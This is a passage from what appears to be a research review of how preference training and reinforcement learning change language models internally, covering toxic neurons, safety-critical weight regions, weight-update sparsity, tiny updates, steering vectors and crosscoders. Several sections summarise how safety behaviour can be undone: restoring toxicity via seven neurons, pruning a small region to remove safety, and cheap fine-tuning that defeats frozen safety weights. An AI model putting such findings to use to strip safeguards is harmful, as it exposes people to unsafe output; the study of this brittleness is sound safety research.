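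They also tested whether the mechanism that produced toxic text before DPO still worked. Intervening on only seven toxic neurons, with no further training, returned the toxicity score to 0.458, close to its level before DPO. This is strong evidence that DPO left the capability to produce toxic text in place, at least in this model.

The change DPO makes looks different from the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in their small models. Those wrappers often sat in a few late components, while DPO's change is spread through the layers before the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from DPO's reference term, which discourages the model from moving far from the original. But this term constrains the probabilities of answers and does not directly limit changes to the weights. Short training or a low learning rate could also keep the changes small, and Lee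 and colleagues did not run DPO without the reference term to check.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them directly should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their averages in the DPO-trained model, then divided the resulting fall in toxicity by the fall from DPO.

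The 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe explained 23.9% of the effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Keeping only neurons whose output vectors promoted recognisably toxic words left between 3 and 59 per model, and these explained even less. Lee and colleagues' account therefore explains part of the effect in GPT-2, the model they studied, but little of it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

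Yang and colleagues then measured how every MLP neuron's contribution to the toxic direction had changed. For neuron i the reduction is

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w

where w is the probe direction scaled to length one. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and nearly all the rest contributed more. The overall reduction is what remains after these opposing changes partly cancel.

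They sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO is positive or negative.

| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | Counteracts toxicity more |
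| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Counteracts toxicity more |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | Adds less toxicity |

The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues described belong to the first group. In Llama, each group holds about a quarter of the neurons concerned. In GPT-2, 90% of those neurons have negative activations, because its activation function gives most neurons values slightly below zero.

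Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. The table gives average toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts, measured with a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
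| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

In two models, the experiment produced less toxic output than DPO did, presumably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward toxicity.

The four groups are the four possible combinations of two signs, and together they contain more than half of the MLP neurons in each model. Any training that reduced toxicity through many small changes would probably produce neurons in all four, so the groups should not be mistaken for four mechanisms. The important finding is how widely the effect is spread.

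Yang and colleagues also showed that small changes spread across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity. Without changing the weights, they altered the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This matched or outperformed DPO in all four models, although the generated text overlapped less with reference text from Wikipedia.

Both studies depend on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so they could no longer be assigned consistently to groups. The experiments change activations, so they don't identify which weights produced the shifts.

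### One small model in which few layers seemed to matter

A study of whole layers reached the opposite conclusion about how widely the effects of preference training are spread. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, with Meta's instruction-tuned version of it. The test data were 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair the measure was

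log p(y₊|x) − log p(y₋|x)

which is larger when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly. Chaudhury copied the activations of one layer at a time from the tuned model into the base model. The copies raised this measure most in the middle layers and had little effect in early or late ones. At layer 9, the four main components of the copied activations had practically the same effect as the full set.

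To identify the layers that mattered most, Chaudhury also fitted a LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It predicted the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign is awkward for the argument, since it means that a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one layer somewhat arbitrarily when neighbouring layers carry similar information, so this result is weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

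A bigger problem is that the comparison does not isolate preference learning. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as having gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison includes everything Meta did between the two versions. It also covers only one pair of models and one small sample of data.

Even if the middle-layer peak also appears in other models, it could still be consistent with the neuron studies. Copying the activations at layer 8 also copies the effects of changes in all the earlier layers, so many small changes in those layers could look like one large effect. In GPT-2, changes throughout the network combined into a fairly consistent shift in one direction.

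### More style than honesty

We can learn little about what a change teaches a model from where it acts. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to show what preference training teaches by making it work through labelled features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an automatically generated label describing, for example, list formatting or flattery.

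They froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter strengthened or weakened selected features. They trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token in the two answers and trains the model to make the preferred answer's average higher by a set margin.

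Ferrao and colleagues sorted the features into alignment features, such as those for honesty, ethics and safety, and style features, such as those for punctuation and headings. The adapter reduced the alignment features' share of active features by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. It raised the style features' share by 155% and 256%, respectively.

To see which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's control over one category at a time and measured the training loss (higher is worse).

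| Features the adapter could not change | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. The two categories were not independent, however. In the larger model, removing both raised the loss by 1.64, well above the 0.96 sum of their separate effects. When only one category was removed, the other probably compensated in part.

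This is good evidence that a model can do well on a common preference dataset largely by improving its presentation. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary preference training does, because the adapter could act at only one layer and only through the autoencoder's features. For example, full SimPO training raised the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.7% to 77.8%, but the adapter reduced it to zero. The automatic sorting of features also agreed only moderately with human judgement in some cases. UltraFeedback, the dataset used, rewards generally good answers, so training on pairs selected for honesty might give a different balance.

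### A small region that safety depends on

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it and choose a different kind of answer, not just avoid certain words. This ability could in principle depend on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched safety-trained models for regions that are vital to safe behaviour but separate from those needed for general usefulness.

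They found regions that made up about 3% of the parameters, or about 2.5% of the ranks when they counted directions in the weight matrices instead of individual weights. Removing these regions made the models much less safe but hardly changed their usefulness. Part of the safety mechanism was therefore both localised and modular in the sense used here.

Wei and colleagues tried to protect the safety-critical regions by preventing later training from changing them, but the models remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning that took little compute.

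### No directions reserved for safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested an idea behind several proposed defences. If safety training changes the weights along a few special directions, a developer might filter later updates to leave those directions unchanged. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

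They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the two differed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions:

W = W_aligned + PₖΔ

Here Δ is the new update, and Pₖ keeps only the part within the top k alignment directions. The same procedure with randomly chosen directions served as a comparison. Usefulness was measured as accuracy on school mathematics, and another model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

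Neither kind of update was concentrated in the alignment directions, although these directions had more effect than random ones in both kinds of training. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 21% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 16% or 17% for random directions. In the model trained on harmful answers, the harmfulness score was 3.29, compared with 3.05 or 3.11 for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is easy to change in these directions, whatever the training is for.

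The effects were less even in Llama-2-7B, where the same test raised accuracy only from 23% to 24% but harmfulness from 1.91 to 2.34. The two scales are hard to compare, but in this model the alignment directions seem to matter more for harmful training than for mathematics. The directions may therefore be partly specialised, though not in a way that would let a developer filter them out cleanly.

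Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy on mathematics. Removing random directions was no worse at separating harmfulness from mathematical accuracy. The pattern was the same for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

They also looked for any other shared directions by measuring how much the main directions of two updates overlap:

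overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k_Q, k_R)

Q and R hold the main directions of the two updates, k_Q and k_R are the numbers of directions, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if the smaller set lies within the larger. If safety had its own directions, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap strongly, since one increases safety and the other reduces it. Instead, the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematical updates. Some of that overlap may come from the set-up, because both updates start from the same aligned model and use similar training, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model.

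Activations gave a similar result. Those from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematical prompts. But this test compares the directions in which activations vary most, and a direction that matters for safety could account for very little of the variation. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and others, which found a single direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are therefore better evidence against large, separate safety subspaces than against the existence of any safety-specific direction.

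### Needed for safety, but not enough to secure it

Wei and colleagues separated safety from usefulness and Ponkshe and colleagues could not, but they measured different things. Wei and colleagues selected weights that mattered for safety but not for usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues started from the largest directions in an update, without selecting them for being separate from usefulness, and studied how later training interacts with them.

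Refusal may depend on both a small set of specialised weights and many weights that other skills share. Removing the specialised weights would then damage only safety, as Wei and colleagues found, but training could still weaken refusal through the shared weights. That would explain why protecting the specialised weights didn't work and why harmful and useful updates look alike. This is an interpretation, because the two papers used different methods and mostly different measures, and nobody has tested it directly on one model. A direct test would check whether the regions from the first study lie within the directions from the second.

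If the interpretation is right, a developer can use the small region to study how refusal works, and perhaps to monitor it. Freezing that region will not prevent further training from making the model unsafe. Finding it also does not help to delete dangerous knowledge, because the weights that support refusal are different from the weights that store that knowledge.

### Is alignment training superficial?

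The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with users. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA* (2023), after they turned a 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference learning. The finding by Lin and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning affected few tokens, mostly stylistic ones, is consistent with the hypothesis. So is later work by Xiangyu Qi and others (2024), which, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, found that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers.

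The toxicity experiments are fairly good evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that the old capability survives. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is consistent with this. It compares each neuron before and after fine-tuning and reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The models were test cases with deliberately planted flaws, including harmful behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to preference learning.

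Other evidence counts against the stronger claim that alignment is a thin layer separate from the model's abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main alignment directions also affect how well a model learns mathematics. In the adapter experiment, the smaller Gemma model solved 53.5% of the mathematics problems before preference training and 4.4% after ordinary SimPO training of the whole model. Ferrao and colleagues did not test whether a little retraining would restore the skill, so it may only have become hard to elicit. Even so, training that mostly rewards style can have large effects on other behaviour.

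The hypothesis is also too broad if it covers all post-training. In the experiments with nested functions and rewriting systems, models learned procedures through reinforcement learning that they had almost never produced before. Those experiments rewarded correct solutions to hard problems, whereas a model can often satisfy a preference for polite or well-formatted answers with what it already knows. How superficial a training stage is probably depends on what the model has to learn, which varies widely among the stages called "alignment".

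"Superficial" can also mean that the new behaviour does not extend far beyond the training situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A change that affects a model's behaviour only in some contexts may still be spread across many weights, since an update can alter every weight in a matrix and leave the matrix's output unchanged for many inputs. So if character training works only in some contexts, developers can't conclude that it changed only a small part of the model.

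## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: how small is the change?

Preference training left GPT-2's toxic neurons almost unchanged and altered its behaviour through many small shifts. In 2025, researchers found that most of a model's weights looked the same after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although teaching a model to solve problems it used to get wrong would seem to need larger changes than preference training. Rounding explains much of that result. Other researchers have since asked how little a model needs to change, and one group improved a model's mathematics by training only thirteen numbers.

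### Most weights look unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. In ten models, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps.

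The changes were spread across the layers, with nearly every matrix receiving a similarly sparse update. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, stayed almost entirely fixed. In the four models whose updates were checked for rank, the rank of the updates averaged over 99% of the maximum.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change would be enough to match full training. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the training from the starting model with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9% rather than 40.3% with DPO and 72.2% rather than 69.8% with PRIME.

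The retrained models also had nearly the same weights as the originals. In the PRIME experiment, 90.5% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, but about four fifths had not changed in the first run and were frozen in the second, so they matched automatically. Only about half of the trained weights can have matched this closely. All of the trained weights matched to within 0.0001, though reinforcement learning may move few weights further than that. The experiment shows that training only the selected weights is sufficient, but it doesn't help a developer choose them in advance, because selecting them requires a complete training run.

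In two DPO runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap stayed above chance when the runs also differed in their data and algorithm. Anyone merging two models trained from the same base can therefore expect many of the same weights to have changed in both.

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for the cause of the sparsity. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point barely changed the share of weights left unchanged, which fell from 69.8% to 68.8%. The training text mattered much more. SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7%. Much of the apparent difference between reinforcement learning and SFT may therefore come from whether the model trains on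 its own text.

### What rounding hides

Most reinforcement learning software runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) argue in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that this format hides most of the changes that training makes to the weights. Rounding to bfloat16 erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size.

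Suppose a weight is 0.02 and one training step changes it by 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning. The smallest change that bfloat16 can register is about 0.02/256, or 0.000078, which is 26 times larger. The software usually keeps a second, more precise 32-bit copy of every weight and adds the step there, so the step is not lost. But the model computes its answers with the rounded bfloat16 copy, which stays the same until about 26 such steps in the same direction have added up. If the steps keep cancelling out, the rounded weight may never change.

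Miahi and Belilovsky trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on mathematics for 400 steps and measured how many weights changed at each step. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change.

Rounding has less effect on SFT because developers usually use larger training steps for it. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe with a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning and 0.00005 for SFT. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At these rates, a weight of 0.02 needs about 78 reinforcement learning steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, but only two SFT steps.

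The rounding threshold for a single step does not fully explain why a weight looks unchanged after a whole run. Over 400 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction, a weight would move by 0.0012, about fifteen times the threshold for a weight of 0.02. The weights that still look unchanged must either be large or have received steps that mostly cancelled out.

The sparsity depends on numerical precision and step size. Miahi and Belilovsky cite work by Idan Shenfeld and others (2025), who found that it disappeared when they trained entirely in 32-bit numbers. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of it by raising the learning rate. Reinforcement learning therefore updates most of the network's weights, but by amounts too small to change the stored numbers.

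### Opposite headlines from the same models

Bai and colleagues report that about 98% of the weights in Qwen3-14B changed, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. They used models released by another group. Zhu and colleagues measured the same release and found that 31.7% of the weights changed after reinforcement learning and 81.2% after SFT.

Differences of this kind can arise from the number format alone. Suppose training moves a weight from 0.02 to 0.02003. Comparing the two values in 32-bit precision shows a change, but comparing them in bfloat16 does not, because both round to the same number.

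The tolerance matters too. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight of that size can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues scaled the tolerance to the size of the weight, treating it as unchanged if

|w₁ − w₀| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w₀|, |w₁|)

where w₀ and w₁ are its values before and after training. For bfloat16 numbers, this is the same as requiring the two values to be identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in a set of mostly newer models, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The gap between the methods survives the correction, but reinforcement learning looks less sparse than it did in the first study. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from an unusually long training effort of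 over 3,000 steps. Shorter runs from the same starting model left 46% to 54% unchanged, as one would expect if small steps gradually add up.

The 98% figure is harder to explain. Bai and colleagues give no tolerance alongside it, and a 32-bit comparison could produce such a high figure. But their measurements are suspiciously similar across training methods. The total size of the change differs by less than 2% between SFT and reinforcement learning, although the learning rates differ by a factor of fifty, and exactly 55.23% of the normalisation weights changed in every variant. They may have compared the trained models with a different version of Qwen3-14B from the one training started from. The difference between the two versions would then be much larger than the effect of either kind of training. Unless someone reproduces the figure, it is weak evidence that the two methods change the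 weights equally.

### Away from the strongest directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that the sparsity is a sign of something more interesting, namely that RLVR avoids the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. One can write any matrix as a sum of outer products,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest σ first. Each term measures how far the input points along v and adds a multiple of u to the output. The singular value σ sets the strength of the term. The matrix's principal directions are the u's and v's of the first few terms.

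According to this theory, reinforcement learning keeps each update small because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating text from elsewhere. The structure of the pretrained matrix then steers the update away from the principal directions, where a small change would disturb the model most. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

Zhu and colleagues compared weight matrices from before and after training in three groups of models. Reinforcement learning left the singular values almost the same and hardly rotated the principal directions, whereas SFT changed both much more. This was also true of the Qwen3-14B pair, in which the two trained versions were about equally good at mathematics. They then marked the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions, and found that reinforcement learning visibly changed these weights less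 often than expected by chance. They found similar patterns in models trained to use tools and in models trained with DPO.

Small steps and rounding could produce some of these results without any steering. No singular value of a weight matrix can change by more than the update's largest singular value, so a small enough update leaves them all almost unchanged. The marked weights also tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its rounded value changes. Rounding would also make separate runs overlap in which weights they change, because all runs from one model start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues did find that small weights changed more often than chance would predict.

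They also tried to test the role of geometry directly. They rotated the matrices in a few layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the model's outputs, then trained it again. In the rotated layers, the overlap with a normal run fell to chance, while it stayed high elsewhere. However, the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the rounding explanation predicts much the same result.

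Their experiments with LoRA are harder to explain by rounding. They tried PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts in the principal directions, and found no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA. At higher learning rates, training with PiSSA often collapsed. In another experiment, they trained only selected weights. Training the half that contributed most to the principal directions worked worst. Training the other half plus the smallest weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training. Reinforcement learning seems to work better away from the principal directions, though rounding may have contributed to the result with selected weights.

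Public models trained with different methods usually also differ in data and learning rate, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning more fairly by training the same model on the same mathematics problems with similar settings. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key matrices, which determine how much each attention head draws on each token. SFT made larger changes overall and altered the MLPs in the middle layers more. It improved mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, but also damaged other abilities more.

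Since MLPs are a main site of factual recall, Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes explained why SFT hurt performance on tests of knowledge. To check, they froze parts of the model during training. This improved results on one difficult science test but worsened results on others, so the location of the damage remains unclear.

### Thirteen numbers

The number of weights that training changes is not the number it needs to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to find the smallest update that would still improve a model's mathematics. Even rank-one LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they designed a smaller version called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix as follows:

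W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + cₘPₘ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions and values of W, usually the top two. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers c₁ to cₘ, and many matrices in the model can share them. With thirteen of these numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters, and to 95% when they trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

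Some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may come from differences in prompts or answer format. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues took the starting model's scores from an earlier study, which reported 88.2% on GSM8K. Training thirteen numbers raised that score by only 3.6 percentage points. The harder tests in the second set are more informative.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
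|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers recovered about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 recovered 87%.

These updates take very few numbers to describe, but they are not sparse, because the shared numbers can change almost every weight in every matrix they apply to. They also act entirely within the principal directions that, according to Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning avoids. A model can evidently improve through changes in those directions, at least when the update is this constrained.

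Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, far too few to teach a model much mathematics, so nearly everything the improved model uses must already have been in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions.

They also propose a reason why SFT needs more parameters. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer, and that bit is only about whether the answer is correct. In SFT, the model has to learn to reproduce every token of an example solution, including wording that doesn't affect the result.

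The findings may depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make the right behaviour unusually easy to bring out. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, but all the tests were in mathematics.

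### One vector per layer

Even a small update to a matrix is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention. They froze all the model's weights and trained one vector per layer, called a steering vector, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each vector is added to the residual stream after its layer and is the same for every token and prompt.

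With these vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% on six mathematics tests, almost the same as the 43.8% it reached with all its weights trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8% with the vectors and 26.4% with full training. The trained models were tested by picking each token at random according to its probability. Tested the same way, the untrained Qwen and Llama models scored 14.3% and 11.7%, but they scored 24.8% and 21.5% when they always picked the most likely token. Always picking the most likely token therefore gave more than a third of Qwen's gain, and about 70% of Llama's, without any training.

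To find out what individual vectors do, Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at only one layer at a time. A vector after the last layer can only change the scores of possible next tokens, since no further layer processes it. In Qwen, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

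The vector one layer earlier worked largely through the last layer's MLP and barely changed the attention patterns. In Qwen, it made the model more likely to write words that describe a procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that begin a comment in code. Some vectors in the middle layers produced larger gains, up to about 40% accuracy in Qwen, but their effects are harder to trace.

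The vectors often worked when transferred to related models. Vectors trained for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Other transfers were much weaker, and one made the recipient worse. Related models therefore seem to share some of the directions that reinforcement learning uses, as expected if those directions already existed after pretraining.

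Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, extended the method to science, programming and instruction following. They trained their vectors to imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of that model's gain on most tasks. The vectors did much worse at imitating models trained in other ways. Vectors placed near the output also did badly, unless their strength could vary from token to token.

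No single direction was responsible for the improvement. As with edits to facts, more than one change can work. On a science test, a small model with the first set of vectors scored 67.5%. Cai and colleagues then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the model still scored 62.0% with the last set.

However, the vectors were similar in that only about 1% to 2% of their squared length lay in the tenth of directions where the model's activations vary most, compared with 10% for a random vector. When Cai and colleagues restricted the vectors to the top 30% of these directions, accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning avoids the strongest directions, but it concerns activations rather than weight matrices and does not depend on counting which rounded weights changed.

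### Old skills, better used

These experiments make it likely that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model generates the text, while vectors taken from it steer the text towards particular kinds of reasoning. The reasoning model provides the cues for when to apply the vectors.

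The share of the reasoning model's advantage that the researchers could rebuild this way depended strongly on how the model was trained. They conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning learn fundamentally different things from models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. Even a successful reconstruction would not show that the base model could reason equally well by itself, because the rebuilt model relies on the trained one to determine when to check a result or try another approach, which is a large part of solving a hard problem.

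Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR on addition problems with two, four or six digits. Dalton trained probes on the model's activations to read the carries, such as the 1 carried from the units to the tens in 47 + 38. The probes worked about equally well after SFT and after RLVR.

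The written reasoning had changed more. Dalton gave each version the reasoning text that another version had written, then asked for the final answer. All three versions were about equally accurate when they received the same text, and all three did better with text from the RLVR version. In this case, training seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use that reasoning. This fits the results with "To" and "Step", where a small change at the start of an answer led to better reasoning later.

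It is unclear whether the models use the carries that the probes detect. When Dalton tried to change carries inside the model, one method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after SFT and 12.5% after RLVR, and another never did. These interventions may have missed the form in which the models use carries. The experiment also covers only one family of models, and the main comparisons leave out unfinished answers, which were a particular problem for the RLVR version.

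*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) provides evidence that post-training also changes a model's internal mechanisms. It traces circuits in several model families and reports that reasoning training produces new, specialised attention heads. SFT and training on another model's answers steadily add heads that stay in use. Reinforcement learning with GRPO adds fewer heads and later drops many of them, and the changes in which heads remain closely follow changes in reward.

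A new head in this sense is an existing part of the network that has taken on a role in the circuit. It may have done something similar before, but too weakly for the analysis to detect, as with some of the heads that joined the box-tracking circuit after arithmetic training. The finding would then be compatible with very small updates, because changing a few shared parameters can strengthen many weak connections at once, and this may make a head important that hardly mattered before.

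Small updates don't rule out new skills like those in the controlled experiments with nested functions and rewriting rules, either. Qwen could already solve at least three quarters of the GSM8K problems before TinyLoRA training, so it may not have needed anything new. None of these studies measured how many trained parameters a model needs to learn a new combination of skills.

If a model can already partly do a task, withholding its reasoning-trained version offers little protection. Someone with only the earlier weights may be able to recover much of the improvement with an update of under 200 bytes. For the same reason, removing the update would leave the underlying abilities in place. A developer also can't assume that a small change in a model's weights means a small change in its capabilities.

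## Comparing models feature by feature

Model diffing compares two versions of a model by their activations instead of their weights. Researchers run both versions on the same text and look for concepts that one represents more strongly than the other. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect this comparison to be easier than understanding a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and should change the model less.

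### One dictionary for two models

Because features overlap, researchers first separate them with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that supplied the labelled features in the preference-training experiment. Its encoder turns each activation vector a from one layer into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

â = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b

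where the decoder vector dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between a and â while keeping the number of active features small. This pressure tends to produce features that each respond to one recognisable concept.

Two autoencoders trained on two models learn separate dictionaries, and nothing guarantees that a feature in one has a counterpart in the other. Jack Lindsey and others introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve this problem. Its encoder reads the activations of both models and produces a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. For a base model and a chat model, the training loss is

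L = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_chat − â_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each model's activations. The last term, the sparsity penalty, adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two decoder vectors, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

If a concept matters only in the chat model, the crosscoder has no use for the base decoder vector, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

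Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat,j‖ − ‖d_base,j‖) / max(‖d_chat,j‖, ‖d_base,j‖))

Δ is 1 if the base vector has zero length, 0 if the chat vector does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. A feature whose chat vector is twice as long as its base vector scores 0.75. Minder and colleagues count features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

### New features that were not new

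Early users of crosscoders found chat-only features and suspected that fine-tuning had introduced the concepts they represented. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using middle-layer activations. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were also present in the base model. The sparsity penalty had hidden their presence there in two ways.

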